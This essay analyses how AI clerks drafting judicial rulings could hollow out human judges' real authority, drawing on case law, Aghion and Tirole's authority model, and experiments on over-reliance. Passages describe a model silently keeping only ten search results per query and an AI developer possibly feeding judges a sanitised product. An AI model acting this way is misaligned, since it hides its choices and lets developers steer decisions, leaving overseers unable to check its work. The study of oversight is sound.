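In *Crinion v IG Markets* (2013), a financial betting company sued customers over their losses and won. About 94% of the words in the judgment came from the closing submissions of the company's barrister, and the properties of the judge's computer file still named the barrister as its author. The English Court of Appeal was scathing, and one of its judges observed that technology had made such copying very easy to do and embarrassingly easy to prove. Yet the court upheld the judgment because the few passages the judge had added showed that he had considered the customers' defence.

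These courts presume that the judge did the work, then look for small signs of it. A few paragraphs in the judge's own words may be enough, or the rejection of one of the winner's arguments. The test has to be generous because many overworked judges borrow text after thinking hard about a case. But these signs are poor evidence when an AI clerk wrote the draft. A competent AI clerk will usually reject a few of the winner's weaker arguments without prompting from the judge, and one that imitates the judge's style will write paragraphs that sound very much like the judge.

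The parties in these cases could also prove the copying only because the originals were in the court file. The customers in *Crinion* could put the barrister's submissions next to the judgment and count the copied words. If a judge adopts an AI clerk's draft, the parties have nothing to compare the ruling with, because the tool wrote new text for the judge alone.

When a judge copies a lawyer's draft, the other side has usually read the lawyer's argument and had a chance to answer it. Nobody outside the judge's office gets to answer an AI clerk's draft. The livestock agencies won in 1938 partly because they had no chance to answer a private draft, although that draft came from their opponents. Copying a lawyer's draft still looks worse than adopting one from a neutral assistant, because the lawyer's is openly partisan.

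### Recommendations and assistants

American federal judges can also adopt the work of a magistrate judge, a junior judge who hears some matters and recommends a result. In *United States v. Raddatz* (1980), a man facing a firearms charge said he had made incriminating statements because federal agents promised to have the charge dismissed. The agents denied making the promise. A magistrate heard the witnesses, believed the agents and recommended allowing the statements into evidence. The district judge read the transcript and accepted the recommendation without hearing the witnesses.

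The Supreme Court upheld this by five votes to four. The statute required the judge to make a fresh determination but not to hold a fresh hearing. The majority added in a footnote that it would be a serious matter for a judge to reject a magistrate's view of who was telling the truth without seeing the witnesses. A judge can therefore agree on the paper record but may have to hear the witnesses before disagreeing. This is sensible, because the magistrate saw the witnesses and the judge did not. But it makes agreeing less work than disagreeing, as a finished draft also does.

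*Raddatz* is a weak precedent for judges who adopt recommendations from an AI clerk's private memos, because the magistrate's report had safeguards that those memos lack. A judicial officer wrote the report, and both sides received it. Either side could object to particular findings, and the judge then had to review those findings afresh. An AI clerk could fit into that procedure if courts published its recommendations and invited objections.

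In 2014 three arbitrators in The Hague ordered Russia to pay about $50 billion to former shareholders of the oil company Yukos. Russia asked the Dutch courts to set the awards aside, partly because the tribunal's assistant, a lawyer named Martin Valasek, had billed around 3,000 hours, more than any of the arbitrators. Russia's expert, the linguist Carole Chaski, compared the writing style of the awards with samples from Valasek and the arbitrators. She concluded that Valasek had written about two-thirds to four-fifths of each of the awards' three main parts.

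A Dutch trial court annulled the awards in 2016 for a different reason and did not rule on the assistant's role. The Hague Court of Appeal reinstated them in 2020. It was willing to assume that Valasek had written substantial parts of the awards, but held that this would not invalidate them, because arbitrators may let an assistant draft as long as they make the decisions and take responsibility for the text. The Dutch Supreme Court rejected Russia's complaint on this point in 2021 and ended the last of the Dutch proceedings in October 2025.

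The Dutch courts therefore didn't need to decide whether Chaski's analysis was reliable. A party who showed that an AI clerk had written 80% of a ruling would still have to prove most of its case, at least in a court that followed the Dutch reasoning in *Yukos*.

### Rulings written with AI

The first important AI case was an appeal before a labour judge in Cartagena, Colombia, in January 2023, about whether an autistic boy's family had to pay fees for his therapy. The judge asked ChatGPT several questions, including whether the law exempted the boy, and openly printed the answers in his ruling for the family.

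Colombia's Constitutional Court reviewed the case in ruling T-323 of 2024 and held that the judge had not let the chatbot replace him, because he had already reached his decision and given legal reasons for it before turning to ChatGPT for support. It also told the body that runs the judiciary to write guidelines on AI. The order of events mattered, as it did in *Anderson*. But the order of paragraphs in a ruling can't show what the judge thought before opening ChatGPT, and another judge who uses it may be less forthcoming.

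In the Argentine province of Chubut, a judge left a chatbot's line in a robbery conviction. The defence did not raise the use of AI, but the judges of the Cámara en lo Penal de Esquel noticed the line while checking how their colleague had answered the defence's objections to the evidence, and they annulled the conviction on their own initiative. According to a later summary by the Superior Tribunal de Justicia del Chubut, they concluded that the ruling might look properly reasoned, but nobody could verify how the judge had produced the reasons.

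The Superior Tribunal de Justicia del Chubut, the province's highest court, thought this put the burden in the wrong place. Under Chubut's criminal procedure code, a court may annul a ruling only for a substantial violation of constitutional guarantees or concrete harm to a party, and uncertainty about how the judge wrote the text is neither. The court accepted that its own directives on AI are binding and that human control must be "real" and critical and come before the ruling. But it held that breaking them doesn't in itself make a ruling void. It sent the case to a new panel to consider the defence's actual complaints, including the claim that the defendant had been working out of town on the day of the robbery.

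The Chubut court went further than the 1941 *Morgan* rule. The American justices protected the decision-maker from questioning, while the Chubut court also declined to conclude much from evidence that was already on the page. Its position has a practical merit, since the convicted man gets the review he asked for, of whether the evidence against him was good enough. But it also means that the requirement of real human control has almost no effect on whether a ruling stands.

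Five weeks later, a Canadian court reached the opposite result. In the Quebec Superior Court's *Association des ressources intermédiaires d'hébergement du Québec (ARIHQ) v. Santé Québec* (2026), a care provider wanted about C$1.2 million from a public health authority for beds it had kept available for 23 months. Their agreement gave it 90 days to file a formal dispute, but it waited almost three years. After a half-day hearing in July 2025, the arbitrator, Michel Jeanniot, dismissed the claim as too late. He supported this with one article, three court decisions and one earlier arbitration award, none of which exist.

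Justice Martin Sheehan annulled the award in April 2026. According to *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI* (2026), an analysis by the international law firm Mayer Brown, this was the first publicly reported annulment of an arbitration award over AI-generated reasoning. Sheehan accepted the use of research assistants, clerks and help with translation or citations, provided that the person who decides remains responsible for the drafting. He also rejected the argument that only an expert could establish the use of AI. Under the ordinary civil standard, delegation had to be more likely than not, and Sheehan found that the five fictitious sources, the only authorities behind the arbitrator's own reasoning, were enough to meet it.

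Sheehan's account of why reasons matter would apply equally to judges. According to an earlier Quebec ruling he quoted, decision-makers often discover that a first impression is wrong only when they try to write down the reasons for it. He also relied on the confidentiality of deliberations, which requires arbitrators to keep outsiders out of the decision. This confidentiality counted against the arbitrator in Quebec, although in Chubut it had protected the judge who used AI.

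Fake sources are weaker evidence of a delegated decision than Sheehan made them sound, because they prove that nobody looked them up but can't show who chose the result. According to Mayer Brown, Jeanniot told the trade publication Global Arbitration Review that he had written the award himself and afterwards asked a legal AI tool to add supporting authorities, which he didn't check. If that is true, he was careless about his sources but did decide the case, and he used AI afterwards, much as the judge in Cartagena did.

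The result may have been right. Sheehan noted that Quebec's Court of Appeal had already accepted similar notice deadlines in contracts, and he rejected a separate argument that this deadline was illegal. A new arbitrator could well dismiss the claim again. But courts reviewing an arbitration in Quebec may not consider whether the arbitrator got the law right, so only the procedure could be challenged. Sheehan thought the arbitrator might have reconsidered after a proper look at the cited decisions, and that possibility was enough to invalidate the ruling.

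He limited the ruling, allowing that an award might survive if the use of AI was minor or concerned a less important issue. He also left open what would happen on an ordinary appeal, where a court reviews the merits and might uphold a decision that contains no error despite a flaw in how it was made. Most judges' decisions are subject to this kind of appeal, so the Quebec Superior Court's ruling is a stronger warning to arbitrators than to judges.

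### When the evidence is thinner

An American case shows how hard it is to prove that someone delegated a ruling to AI when the ruling contains no fake citations. In *Petition to Vacate Arbitration Award*, LaPaglia (2025) asked a federal court in California to cancel the award in an arbitration he had lost to Valve, which runs the online game store Steam, alleging that the arbitrator had let ChatGPT decide. *US Court Considered whether to Vacate an Award*, an article from SVAMC, an arbitration centre in Silicon Valley, lists much of his evidence. The arbitrator had issued a 29-page award 15 days after the last written arguments, over the Christmas holidays. He had mentioned using ChatGPT for other writing and wanting to finish before a trip. According to LaPaglia, the award also included facts about the games industry that neither side had put in evidence.

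The speed proves very little, since 29 pages in 15 days is about two pages a day. The facts from outside the case are more serious, but they would be a problem wherever the arbitrator found them, even in a newspaper. The 1936 *Morgan* ruling already barred decision-makers from using evidence that nobody had introduced. The weakest evidence is in an extract from the petition published by The Volokh Conspiracy (2025). A clerk for LaPaglia's lawyer had asked ChatGPT whether a human or an AI wrote one paragraph, and it answered that the awkward and repetitive phrasing suggested AI. People write awkward, repetitive paragraphs too, and a chatbot's guess about authorship isn't reliable evidence.

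The court did not consider any of this. Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* reports that the court dismissed the petition in December 2025 because the case raised no question of federal law and involved less than the $75,000 needed to bring it to federal court on other grounds. The case therefore set no precedent on AI arbitrators, though lawyers sometimes cite it as one.

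The timing of a draft can be much better evidence. In a Colombian trial for sexual offences against a child under 14, the defence found a draft judgment in the digital case file before the parties had made their closing arguments. The draft already assessed the evidence and sentenced the defendant to 18 years in prison. It also showed signs of AI use. Colombia's Supreme Court overruled a lower court in Cali and upheld the defendant's rights to due process and an impartial trial, according to El Cronista's *Corte Suprema pone freno a una escandalosa sentencia hecha con inteligencia artificial*.

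The main problem here was the draft's timing, since a human clerk's draft conviction would have been just as alarming at that stage. Yet judges often prepare before they hear argument. California judges publish tentative rulings before hearings, and bench memos routinely recommend a result. Those practices are easier to defend because the parties have already filed their written arguments and, when there is a tentative ruling, can read and challenge it. AI makes early drafts very easy to produce, so more files will probably contain one before the parties have finished. Courts will need to distinguish more clearly between preparing for a decision and making it too soon.

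### A judge who agrees with every draft

A future judge in a seat reserved for humans might receive 300 AI drafts a year, read each one in full, find it convincing and sign it. Whether this is lawful depends on whether the judge also studies the evidence and the parties' arguments. A judge who does so has considered and appraised them, which meets the 1936 test even if the judge never changes a word of the drafts. No court in these cases required a judge to sometimes disagree with an assistant.

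If the judge reads only the drafts, it is less certain whether the ruling is valid. This resembles the original complaint that the Secretary of Agriculture knew the case only through his staff. But the 1936 ruling let assistants sift and analyse evidence, so a defender could argue that a full and fair summary is enough. If the judge signs without reading anything, the ruling would plainly be invalid. The parties would receive the same document in all three situations.

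Most of the clues that have exposed delegation so far would also disappear as AI clerks improved:

| Clue | Where it appeared | With a better AI clerk |
|---|---|---|
| Invented authorities | Quebec arbitration | Rare or absent |
| Leftover chatbot text | Chubut robbery conviction | Absent if the tool delivers a clean document |
| Text copied from one side | *Cojocaru* and *Crinion* | Replaced by new text with no original in the file |
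| A draft dated before closing arguments | Cali trial | Still visible, if the file keeps the draft |
| The judge's own disclosure | Cartagena therapy case | Still possible, if the judge volunteers it |

Appeal courts also look at one case at a time. A judge who has adopted 3,000 drafts in ten years without changing any may have stopped deciding, but the ruling under appeal may still be good. Even if the losing side obtained figures on how often the judge changed drafts, they would be ambiguous.

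A more basic obstacle is that rules about invalid rulings mostly protect the parties from harm. Chubut requires a substantial violation of guarantees or concrete harm. Mayer Brown explain that English law allows a court to set aside an arbitration award for serious irregularity only if it caused "substantial injustice", so a challenge could fail if the outcome would have been the same without it. An AI clerk that decides every case correctly causes no injustice of that kind, so no party has a complaint that these courts would recognise, even though the judge has lost real authority.

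In France, only a natural person may carry out an arbitrator's mandate. Mayer Brown suggest that this rule would also strengthen a challenge to an award that a human signed but an AI system decided, though they cite no French ruling that has tested the idea. If courts accepted it, a constitution that reserved a judgeship for humans might also implicitly require the human to do the judging. The losing side would then have a legal objection even to a correct ruling, but would still need evidence of what had happened in the judge's office.

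## Can a human judge keep real authority when AI does most of the work?

A human judge can keep real authority while an AI clerk does most of the work, but only by forming an independent view in the cases where the two would disagree. An accurate clerk makes this harder because the judge has little reason to look closely and few clues about where to look. Economists described a similar problem in companies long before courts had AI, and their model helps show what a judge in a seat reserved for humans could lose.

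### The boss who approves what she hasn't studied

In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole (1997) asked why people with the right to decide often don't control the decision. Shareholders, for example, have limited control over a company's directors. The directors may follow the top executives, who often approve whatever their divisions propose.

In their model, a boss has formal authority over which project to choose, and a subordinate looks into the options and recommends one. Each decides how much effort to put into learning about the projects. The boss succeeds with probability E and the subordinate with probability e. If the boss is informed, she picks the project she likes best, whatever the subordinate recommends. If she isn't, she rationally approves his proposal, because a project chosen blindly could be terrible, while his favourite will probably do her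 some good. He then has real authority, although she could legally overrule him at any time.

In a court, the judge is the boss, the clerk is the subordinate and the projects are possible rulings. The clerk settles the cases in which it has a proposal and the judge has no informed view, which make up (1 − E) × e of the total. An AI clerk can produce a proposal in every case, so e is 1 and the clerk's share is 1 − E. A judge who works through 60% of the cases leaves 40% to the clerk. If the caseload doubles and the judge's hours stay the same, E falls to 30% and the clerk's share rises to 70%, although the judge's legal powers haven't changed.

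Urgency has a similar effect in the model. A boss with little time investigates only briefly, and if she trusts the subordinate enough, she approves his proposal without checking it.

A company can benefit from having overloaded managers. Subordinates who expect to be overruled have less reason to investigate, so a boss who is too busy to interfere gets more initiative from staff. Aghion and Tirole conclude that the best-run firm is always somewhat overloaded. A judge with an AI clerk doesn't get this benefit, because the software will write the next draft no matter how many the judge has rejected.

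### Which figure measures hollowing?

Even when an AI clerk settles 70% of cases, the judge might have reached the same result in most of them. If the clerk and the judge would differ in 5% of cases, and the judge's own investigations are spread evenly across all cases, the judge signs an unwanted outcome in 2% of cases when E is 60% and in 3.5% when E is 30%. This drop in E raises the clerk's share of cases by 30 percentage points but the share of unwanted outcomes by only 1.5.

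By the economists' definition, the 70% measures the clerk's real authority, because the subordinate has it whenever the boss approves without knowing, even if she would have agreed. The 70% is also the most the judge could lose if the clerk changed. The 3.5%, which someone who cares only about results might prefer, measures only what she has lost so far. If a software update raised the rate of disagreement from 5% to 30%, unwanted outcomes would rise to 12% for the judge who investigates 60% of cases, and to 21% for the one who investigates 30%.

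Either judge would probably notice such a large change in the cases they still work through, but could more easily miss a small change in one kind of case. If one case in ten is a dispute between a human and an AI system, and the 5% of cases in which the clerk and the judge disagree are all of this kind, they disagree in half of these disputes. A judge who investigates 30% of the disputes would sign an unwanted outcome in 35% of them, although the figure for the whole docket would still be 3.5%. The best measure of hollowing in a reserved judgeship is therefore the clerk's share of the cases that the seat exists to protect.

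That share is hard to observe. Aghion and Tirole suggest using questionnaires, checking whom the decisions benefit, counting how often the boss overrules the subordinate, or finding out whom people in the organisation try to please. They warn that the count can be misleading, because a subordinate may not propose something he knows the boss will refuse.

The last of their measures might work surprisingly well in a court. If lawyers start writing their briefs to persuade the software instead of the judge, they presumably think the software matters more. They could also exploit the way the software responds to briefs. Ho and Martin (2026), in *An AI Playground for the Courts*, had a model draft questions for appeal judges to ask at a hearing, and the number of questions it wrote on each issue was roughly proportional to the space the issue took up in the briefs. Human judges, by contrast, often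 use a hearing to press the parties on what they avoided.

### A better clerk gives the judge less reason to check

The model also predicts how much a sensible judge will investigate. The boss's expected payoff is

E × B + (1 − E) × e × α × B − g(E)

where B is the value to her of getting her preferred outcome and g(E) is the cost of her own effort. The number α, between 0 and 1, measures how well the subordinate's choices suit her. In the simplest version, it is the probability that both would choose the same project. She keeps investigating until a little more effort would cost as much as it gains her:

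(1 − αe) × B = g′(E)

The left side is the benefit of a little more checking, and it shrinks as the subordinate becomes better informed or closer to the boss's views. With an AI clerk that always has a proposal and agrees with the judge 90% of the time, the benefit is 0.1 × B. If agreement rises to 95%, the benefit halves to 0.05 × B. If the cost of effort grows with the square of E, the judge responds by halving E:

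| | Earlier clerk | Better clerk |
|---|---|---|
| Cases where clerk and judge would differ | 10% | 5% |
| Cases where the judge forms an informed view | 60% | 30% |
| Cases the clerk settles | 40% | 70% |
| Outcomes the judge would not have chosen | 4% | 3.5% |

I chose these numbers to make the arithmetic simple, but the direction of the result follows from the model. The judge gets slightly better results by their own standards and does half the work, but decides half as many cases. The more accurate the clerk, the more the judge is justified in deferring to it, and the less the judge decides. Telling judges to check harder doesn't solve this, because each extra hour of checking finds fewer mistakes than the last.

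This is a real loss only if a court needs more from a judge than correct answers. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes how AI models could check whether judges' decisions follow plausibly from precedent, and presents AI judging as the obvious last stage of that process. But it says there may be "representational or humanistic reasons" to keep human judges. A reserved judgeship would rest on such reasons, since its purpose is to give humans a say.

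Whoever chooses the standard of accuracy for human judges has a lot of authority over them, and checking their rulings against precedent could itself weaken their authority. If AI judges had written most of the precedents, a human who departed from them would appear to be making errors, even if the human was there to bring a different view.

Ebrahimi Afrouzi argues in *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster* that accuracy is not enough. Even if an AI system perfectly predicted how a good human judge would decide, its prediction would come from correlations, such as patterns of syntax in legal texts, instead of the kind of rationale that a valid decision needs. This objection is strong against a system that only predicts who wins, but less convincing against one that writes out an argument, because a human judge can examine the argument and adopt it if it is good.

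### Do AI models judge as humans do?

The two-project version of the model represents disagreement between the clerk and the judge as a single number, but the subject of their disagreement also matters. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a simulated appeal in a war crimes case that 31 American federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. The materials varied in how sympathetic the defendant seemed and in whether the lower court's decision agreed with precedent. Sympathy for the defendant swayed the judges. GPT-4o's decisions depended strongly on precedent and not on sympathy, much like those of law students tested earlier. Attempts to instruct it to behave more like the judges mostly failed.

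Eric Posner described further experiments in an April 2026 lecture, reported in the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* One tested which state's law should apply to a dispute. The human judges reached inconsistent results and sometimes made mistakes of fact or law, while the AI models applied the rules consistently and made no such mistakes. Posner doesn't regard this as a clear victory for the models. Law students also apply rules rigidly, and he asked the audience whether they would want students as judges.

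Thirty-one judges are a small sample, and GPT-4o is an old model, though later experiments found the same pattern. If the pattern holds, its effect on a reserved judgeship depends on the laws. An AI clerk that sticks to the rules would help humans whose rights are written clearly into a constitution, because sympathy for the other side would not sway it. It would hurt them if a digital majority had written most of the ordinary laws and humans needed a judge to read a vague protection generously. The judge might have been willing to do that, but the clerk's draft would probably not suggest it.

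Vague protections often depend on what is "reasonable", and models' views on this differ from the public's. Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026), in *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, put 25 questions to 500 people and 26 models from six companies. About half of the people estimated what was legally reasonable, and the rest estimated what would be ideal. The models' answers mostly fell within the range of the human ones, but on several questions they were more favourable to governments and companies:

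| What is reasonable? | People's median | Models' median |
|---|---|---|
| Days the government can detain an immigrant before removal | 10 | 90 |
| Weeks before a criminal trial | 6 | 12 |
| Minutes for a traffic stop | 12 | 15 |
| Share of profits a car maker spends on extra safety features | 15% | 5% |
| Months a former employee can't work for a competitor | 6 | 12 |

The first row is weaker evidence against the models than it seems, because they may have been recalling a statute that most people don't know. American law generally gives the government 90 days to remove someone after a final order. The questions also gave almost no context, and nobody can say that 12 minutes is the right length for a traffic stop. The main concern for judges is that a clerk could turn a question of judgment into a number that looks like a fact.

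Patel and colleagues also found that the models' answers resembled those of older, white, male and more educated people slightly more than those of other groups. Many American judges fit that description. On this measure, AI clerks might reinforce leanings courts already have rather than introduce new ones.

### One clerk for the whole bench

AI clerks vary less than human clerks, whose differences partly cancel out. On 20 of the 25 questions about reasonableness, the spread of the models' answers differed significantly from that of people's answers, and was usually much narrower. Most models answered 24 when asked how many hours' notice a landlord should give before entering a home. Judges who consult three different AI products may therefore get less of a second opinion than they expect.

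However, models do differ on some legal questions. In *The AI's Philosophy of Contract*, Rizner, who works for a company that sells legal technology, calls choosing a model an exercise of legal judgment. He compares it to taking a side in an old debate about whether a contract is a promise to keep or an option to pay damages instead. When a court buys one product for all its judges, the officials who approve the purchase make a small part of that legal judgment for them.

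The developer can also influence the judges' answers, even by accident. Ho and Martin trace ChatGPT's frequent use of the word "delve" to workers in Nigeria and Kenya, who use the word more often and produced much of the data for its later training. That quirk is harmless, but the same process could change how a model interprets an ordinary word in a statute. If judges treat the model as a neutral guide to the word's meaning, some of the power to interpret the law passes to the developer.

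A company could also do this on purpose. Uber once identified police regulators among its users and showed them a fake version of its app, full of cars that never arrived. Ho and Martin worry that an AI company could give judges a sanitised product, or use a judge's questions to the software to plan its defence in a lawsuit. Contracts can forbid both. The risk would be greater for a reserved judgeship, because the clerk's makers, or other copies of the same model, might often have a stake in the outcome of a case.

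Even a neutral clerk makes choices that the judge never sees. Ho and Martin asked Claude Fable 5 to find out whether a federal agency had properly answered objections to its decision to withdraw some environmental regulations. The public had sent in 88,800 comments. In 18 minutes the model downloaded and read more than 500,000 words of them and wrote a structured memo with precise citations. The memo was a useful start, but according to its log, the model had kept only the top ten results of each search. A judge reading the memo alone could not have known which objections the model might have missed.

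AI can also show a judge more than human clerks would. Justice Stephen Breyer once attached a 43-page appendix to a dissent, listing federal offices whose heads had a certain protection from dismissal. A Stanford research tool did the same search of the federal statutes in under an hour. It found 93% of his entries and at least eight plausible ones he had missed, including an office whose protection the Supreme Court struck down about a decade later. A human judge whose colleagues were mostly faster AI judges would badly need this kind of help.

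Relying on AI for years could make a judge less able to work without it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people and firms stop investing in a human skill once they expect machines to take over the task. Courts are particularly vulnerable to this because some judges learned the work as clerks. If AI does the clerks' work, the next generation of judges will have had less practice at reading a large file and finding what is wrong with it. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, forming an informed view becomes harder, so E falls even if the caseload doesn't change. The effect would take decades to show among newly appointed judges, and by then few people might be left to teach the skill.

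### Three human seats out of nine

On a court with several judges, a shared clerk can undo the protection that reserved seats are meant to provide. Suppose a supreme court reserves three of its nine seats for humans and must decide whether humans have a constitutional right to keep land that an AI-run company wants. Working unaided, all three human judges would uphold the right. The other six judges split four to two against it, so the right would survive five to four.

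Now suppose all the judges get the same AI draft, which rejects the right. The right survives only if none of the three humans follows the draft. If each follows it 80% of the time, independently of the others, the chance that none does is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%.

| Chance that each human follows the draft | Right survives | All three humans vote against it |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.8% | 51% |
| 30% | 34% | 3% |
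| 10% | 73% | 0.1% |

The right has an even chance only if each human judge follows the draft no more than about one time in five, which is a demanding standard. In the Spanish experiment on guilt, few people fully endorsed a plainly wrong assessment, so the 80% figure may be too pessimistic for obvious errors. But a draft on a contested constitutional right would not be obviously wrong, and it would come with good arguments.

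Two assumptions in the example lower the right's chance of surviving. The first is that the three human judges decide independently. Judges who read the same draft and talk to each other may well be persuaded together or not at all, in which case the right survives 20% of the time when they follow 80% of drafts, and 70% when they follow 30%. The second is that the right needs all three human votes. If the other six judges split three to three, two human votes are enough, and the right survives 78% of the time when each human independently follows 30% of drafts, but still only 10% of the time when each follows 80%.

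The clerk's influence can also help. If the clerk's draft defended a right that the human judges would have overlooked, their willingness to follow the draft would protect that right.

### The powers a judge still has

The most obvious argument that judges keep real authority is that they can reject any draft. This veto may give a judge more control than the number of rejected drafts suggests. An AI clerk with detailed instructions and years of the judge's edits will stop proposing rulings that the judge would refuse, so a judge who never rejects a draft could be in complete control. Judges also don't seem to face a special penalty for using the veto. In two survey experiments with three representative American samples, Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy found no support for some ethicists' fear that the public will punish a judge who departs from an algorithm's advice.

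A veto can help even a judge who knows little about the case. In Aghion and Tirole's basic model, an uninformed boss approves whatever her subordinate proposes. But they note that if some of the options would do her serious harm, she can refuse to approve anything until the subordinate proves that his proposal isn't one of them. A judge could likewise refuse to sign until the clerk produces the page of testimony that supports a finding. This works when the judge can check the proof, as with a quotation or a date, but not when the clerk claims that no contrary precedent exists.

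Judges can also control the questions. If a judge decides that a land case is about fair compensation instead of the efficient use of land, the clerk's research follows from that choice. Models aren't yet very good at making that choice. Ho and Martin write that "answering a question is not the same as asking it". But a judge needs to know enough to ask well. When Ho and Martin gave a model a question containing a false account of an earlier ruling, it based its reasoning on that account. Three human judges would also be one vote short of getting a question heard on a supreme court that picks its cases by the American four-vote rule.

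Judges who lose a vote can dissent. A dissent doesn't change the result, but the public can learn from it what happened, and a later court can adopt its argument. AI would make dissenting easier, because an outnumbered judge could have it research and draft the best opposing argument in an afternoon. But the judge must first disagree, and in the nine-seat example, if each human follows 80% of drafts, no human judge objects about half the time.

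A deeper reply is that judges make a decision their own, whoever wrote the words, if they read the draft, test its reasoning and would stand by it after reflection. People often adopt others' arguments without losing their independence. *Generative Misinterpretation* (2026), a critique of using language models to interpret legal texts, argues that any human or computer can put words on a page, but that a legitimate act of interpretation requires something more. A judge's considered endorsement could plausibly meet that requirement. It would also answer Ebrahimi Afrouzi's objection, since the judge would hold the rationale even if the machine didn't.

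I think this reply succeeds when the judge would have refused a draft for the other side, which is the test for hollowing. In close cases, the judge might accept a draft for either side, so whoever chooses which draft the judge sees also chooses who wins. Posner told his audience that when a case could go either way, he wants "a human to flip the coin". A judge who receives only one finished draft may not realise that the case was close.

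The remaining reply is that AI frees time for the cases that matter. Aghion and Tirole distinguish a boss who approves everything because she is uninformed from one who deliberately leaves small matters to her staff and steps in on important ones. The second boss gives up very little authority. Suppose the clerk and the judge would differ in five of 100 cases. A judge who investigates 60 cases at random will catch three of the five on average and sign two outcomes she would have rejected. A judge who investigates only 30, but picks them well enough to include four of the five, will sign one. She investigates half as many cases but controls more of those where her judgment would change the outcome.

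The judge must be able to tell which cases are hard. If the AI clerk sorts the docket into easy and hard cases, it will label as easy the hard cases it fails to recognize. Asking the software the same question several times may not reveal a close case either, because its answers can suggest consensus on a question that divides people. When asked for a reasonable price for a permit to demonstrate in a park, the models answered exactly $50 at least half the time, while people's answers typically differed from the human median by $75.

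### Would the public notice?

An experiment on fairness suggests that people affected by rulings might not object if judges stopped deciding them. In *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026) ran two studies with 7,651 participants, who rated sentencing, bail and arbitration decisions made by a human, an algorithm, or a human who had reviewed an algorithm's recommendation. Three of the researchers had earlier asked how a robot judge would affect procedural fairness, in *Having Your Day in Robot Court*.

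*Mitigating the Judicial Human-AI Fairness Gap* (2026), a University of Hong Kong summary of a research talk, reports that study participants considered an algorithm less fair than a human. Adding a human reviewer removed this gap, whether the review was thorough or brief. The gap closed completely among white and conservative participants, but only partly among Black liberals. Chen and colleagues warn of "human-washing", in which token oversight makes a flawed algorithmic process look legitimate.

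This would help to hide a judge's loss of real authority. A court that spends an hour on each AI draft gets little more credit for fairness than one that spends a minute, so public opinion gives it little reason to spend the hour. Disclosing the judge's limited role might not help much, because the participants knew about the human's limited involvement and still rated the procedure as fair. But they were rating other people's cases. Someone who had lost a home or a child after a one-minute review would probably feel differently, and the partial effect among Black liberals suggests that some groups already do.

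A reserved judgeship could have the same effect on a larger scale. Humans who see three human judges on the supreme court may feel protected and stop asking what those judges do. Kulveit and colleagues argue that people keep institutions serving their interests through explicit control, such as voting, and through doing work the institutions need, since officials can refuse, complain or use their discretion. A human-only seat preserves some explicit control. But if the judge only has to sign decisions, most of the influence that comes from doing the work is gone.

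They expect that democratic processes "might persist formally but become less meaningful", with politicians asking AI systems what to enact and even what the law is. Reviewing those systems might then require more AI. If AI systems wrote laws too complex for any human to follow unaided, no amount of time or effort would let a judge form an independent view, and the judge's E would be close to zero in those cases.

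This is a forecast, and the effects seen in courts so far are much milder. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found, for example, that risk scores have changed judges' decisions only modestly. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios like this one, points out that they assume technological progress continues uninterrupted while humans lose influence. Courts could interrupt that loss themselves, as Quebec's did when they told judges not to let AI draft their reasons.

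Kulveit and colleagues doubt such resistance mainly because firms that keep humans in charge lose to firms that don't. A supreme court can't go out of business, so this competitive pressure applies less directly to judges. But people with commercial disputes can often choose a private arbitrator instead. The American Arbitration Association has already developed an AI arbitration platform, and the University of Chicago Law School reports that such systems promise much faster and cheaper decisions. If the systems work as promised, a human judge who insists on reading every file could keep full authority over a shrinking number of commercial cases. Criminal prosecutions can't move to private arbitration, so human judges would face less of this pressure in criminal cases.

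## Which working arrangements keep the decision with the judge?

Judges are most likely to keep the decision if they study a case before seeing the AI clerk's answer, have enough time to do so, and get some help from people. Other arrangements can support this, but each has a drawback and can fail. Most of the evidence comes from members of the public answering short questions. Only targeted training has been tested in a large trial with sitting judges.

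### Deciding before reading the AI's answer

In one arrangement, the judge reads the file and writes down a provisional result with a sentence or two of reasons before opening the AI draft. Psychologists call such methods cognitive forcing because they make people think before they can accept advice.

*AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulative chatbots, reviews earlier experiments with these methods. In one-off decisions, the methods reduced automation bias more reliably than explaining the AI's advice did. But three of the methods failed in a 373-person study of decisions about psychiatric violence risk, particularly among people who don't enjoy hard thinking.

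People also often abandon an answer they recorded before consulting an AI. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) had 68 people judge whether claims about COVID-19 were true. In half of the sessions, participants recorded an answer and then questioned a single AI adviser, which argued for a side chosen at random. In 140 sessions, the participant started with the right answer and the adviser argued for the wrong one. By the end, 49.3% of those answers were still right. When the participant was wrong and the adviser was right, 74.7% switched. Participants therefore followed good advice more often than bad, but they still gave up a right answer about half the time when the adviser argued against it. The Spanish experiments on guilt had a similar result.

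Confidence seems to help people keep their first view. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports a small experiment with 27 participants, in which those who were more confident in their first answer were less likely to switch to a different one from the AI (an odds ratio of 0.58). This held after the researchers accounted for whether the AI was right. A judge who has studied the file properly may therefore resist an AI's draft, whether it is good or bad.

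The main drawback is the time it takes to read the file. People also dislike being slowed down. According to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), earlier research found that the methods that reduced over-reliance most were often the ones users found frustrating or cumbersome. A busy judge could comply by glancing at the file for two minutes and typing "dismiss, probably", which would record very little independent judgment.

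### Asking for evidence instead of a conclusion

A judge can also ask the AI clerk to find information without asking who should win. If the dispute is over whether a debt claim was filed too late, the judge might ask for every document that mentions a payment, with the page and exact words, and then personally work out the deadline.

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) compared two kinds of help on 122 questions about which an AI model had low confidence. Showing people the model's top two answers raised their accuracy by 17.4 percentage points when the model was right. When it was wrong, the gain was 5.3 points and not statistically significant. Other participants answered sub-questions without seeing the model's answers, and their results didn't show the same gap. This is consistent with less over-reliance on the model, though it doesn't prove that sub-questions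 would work for a judge.

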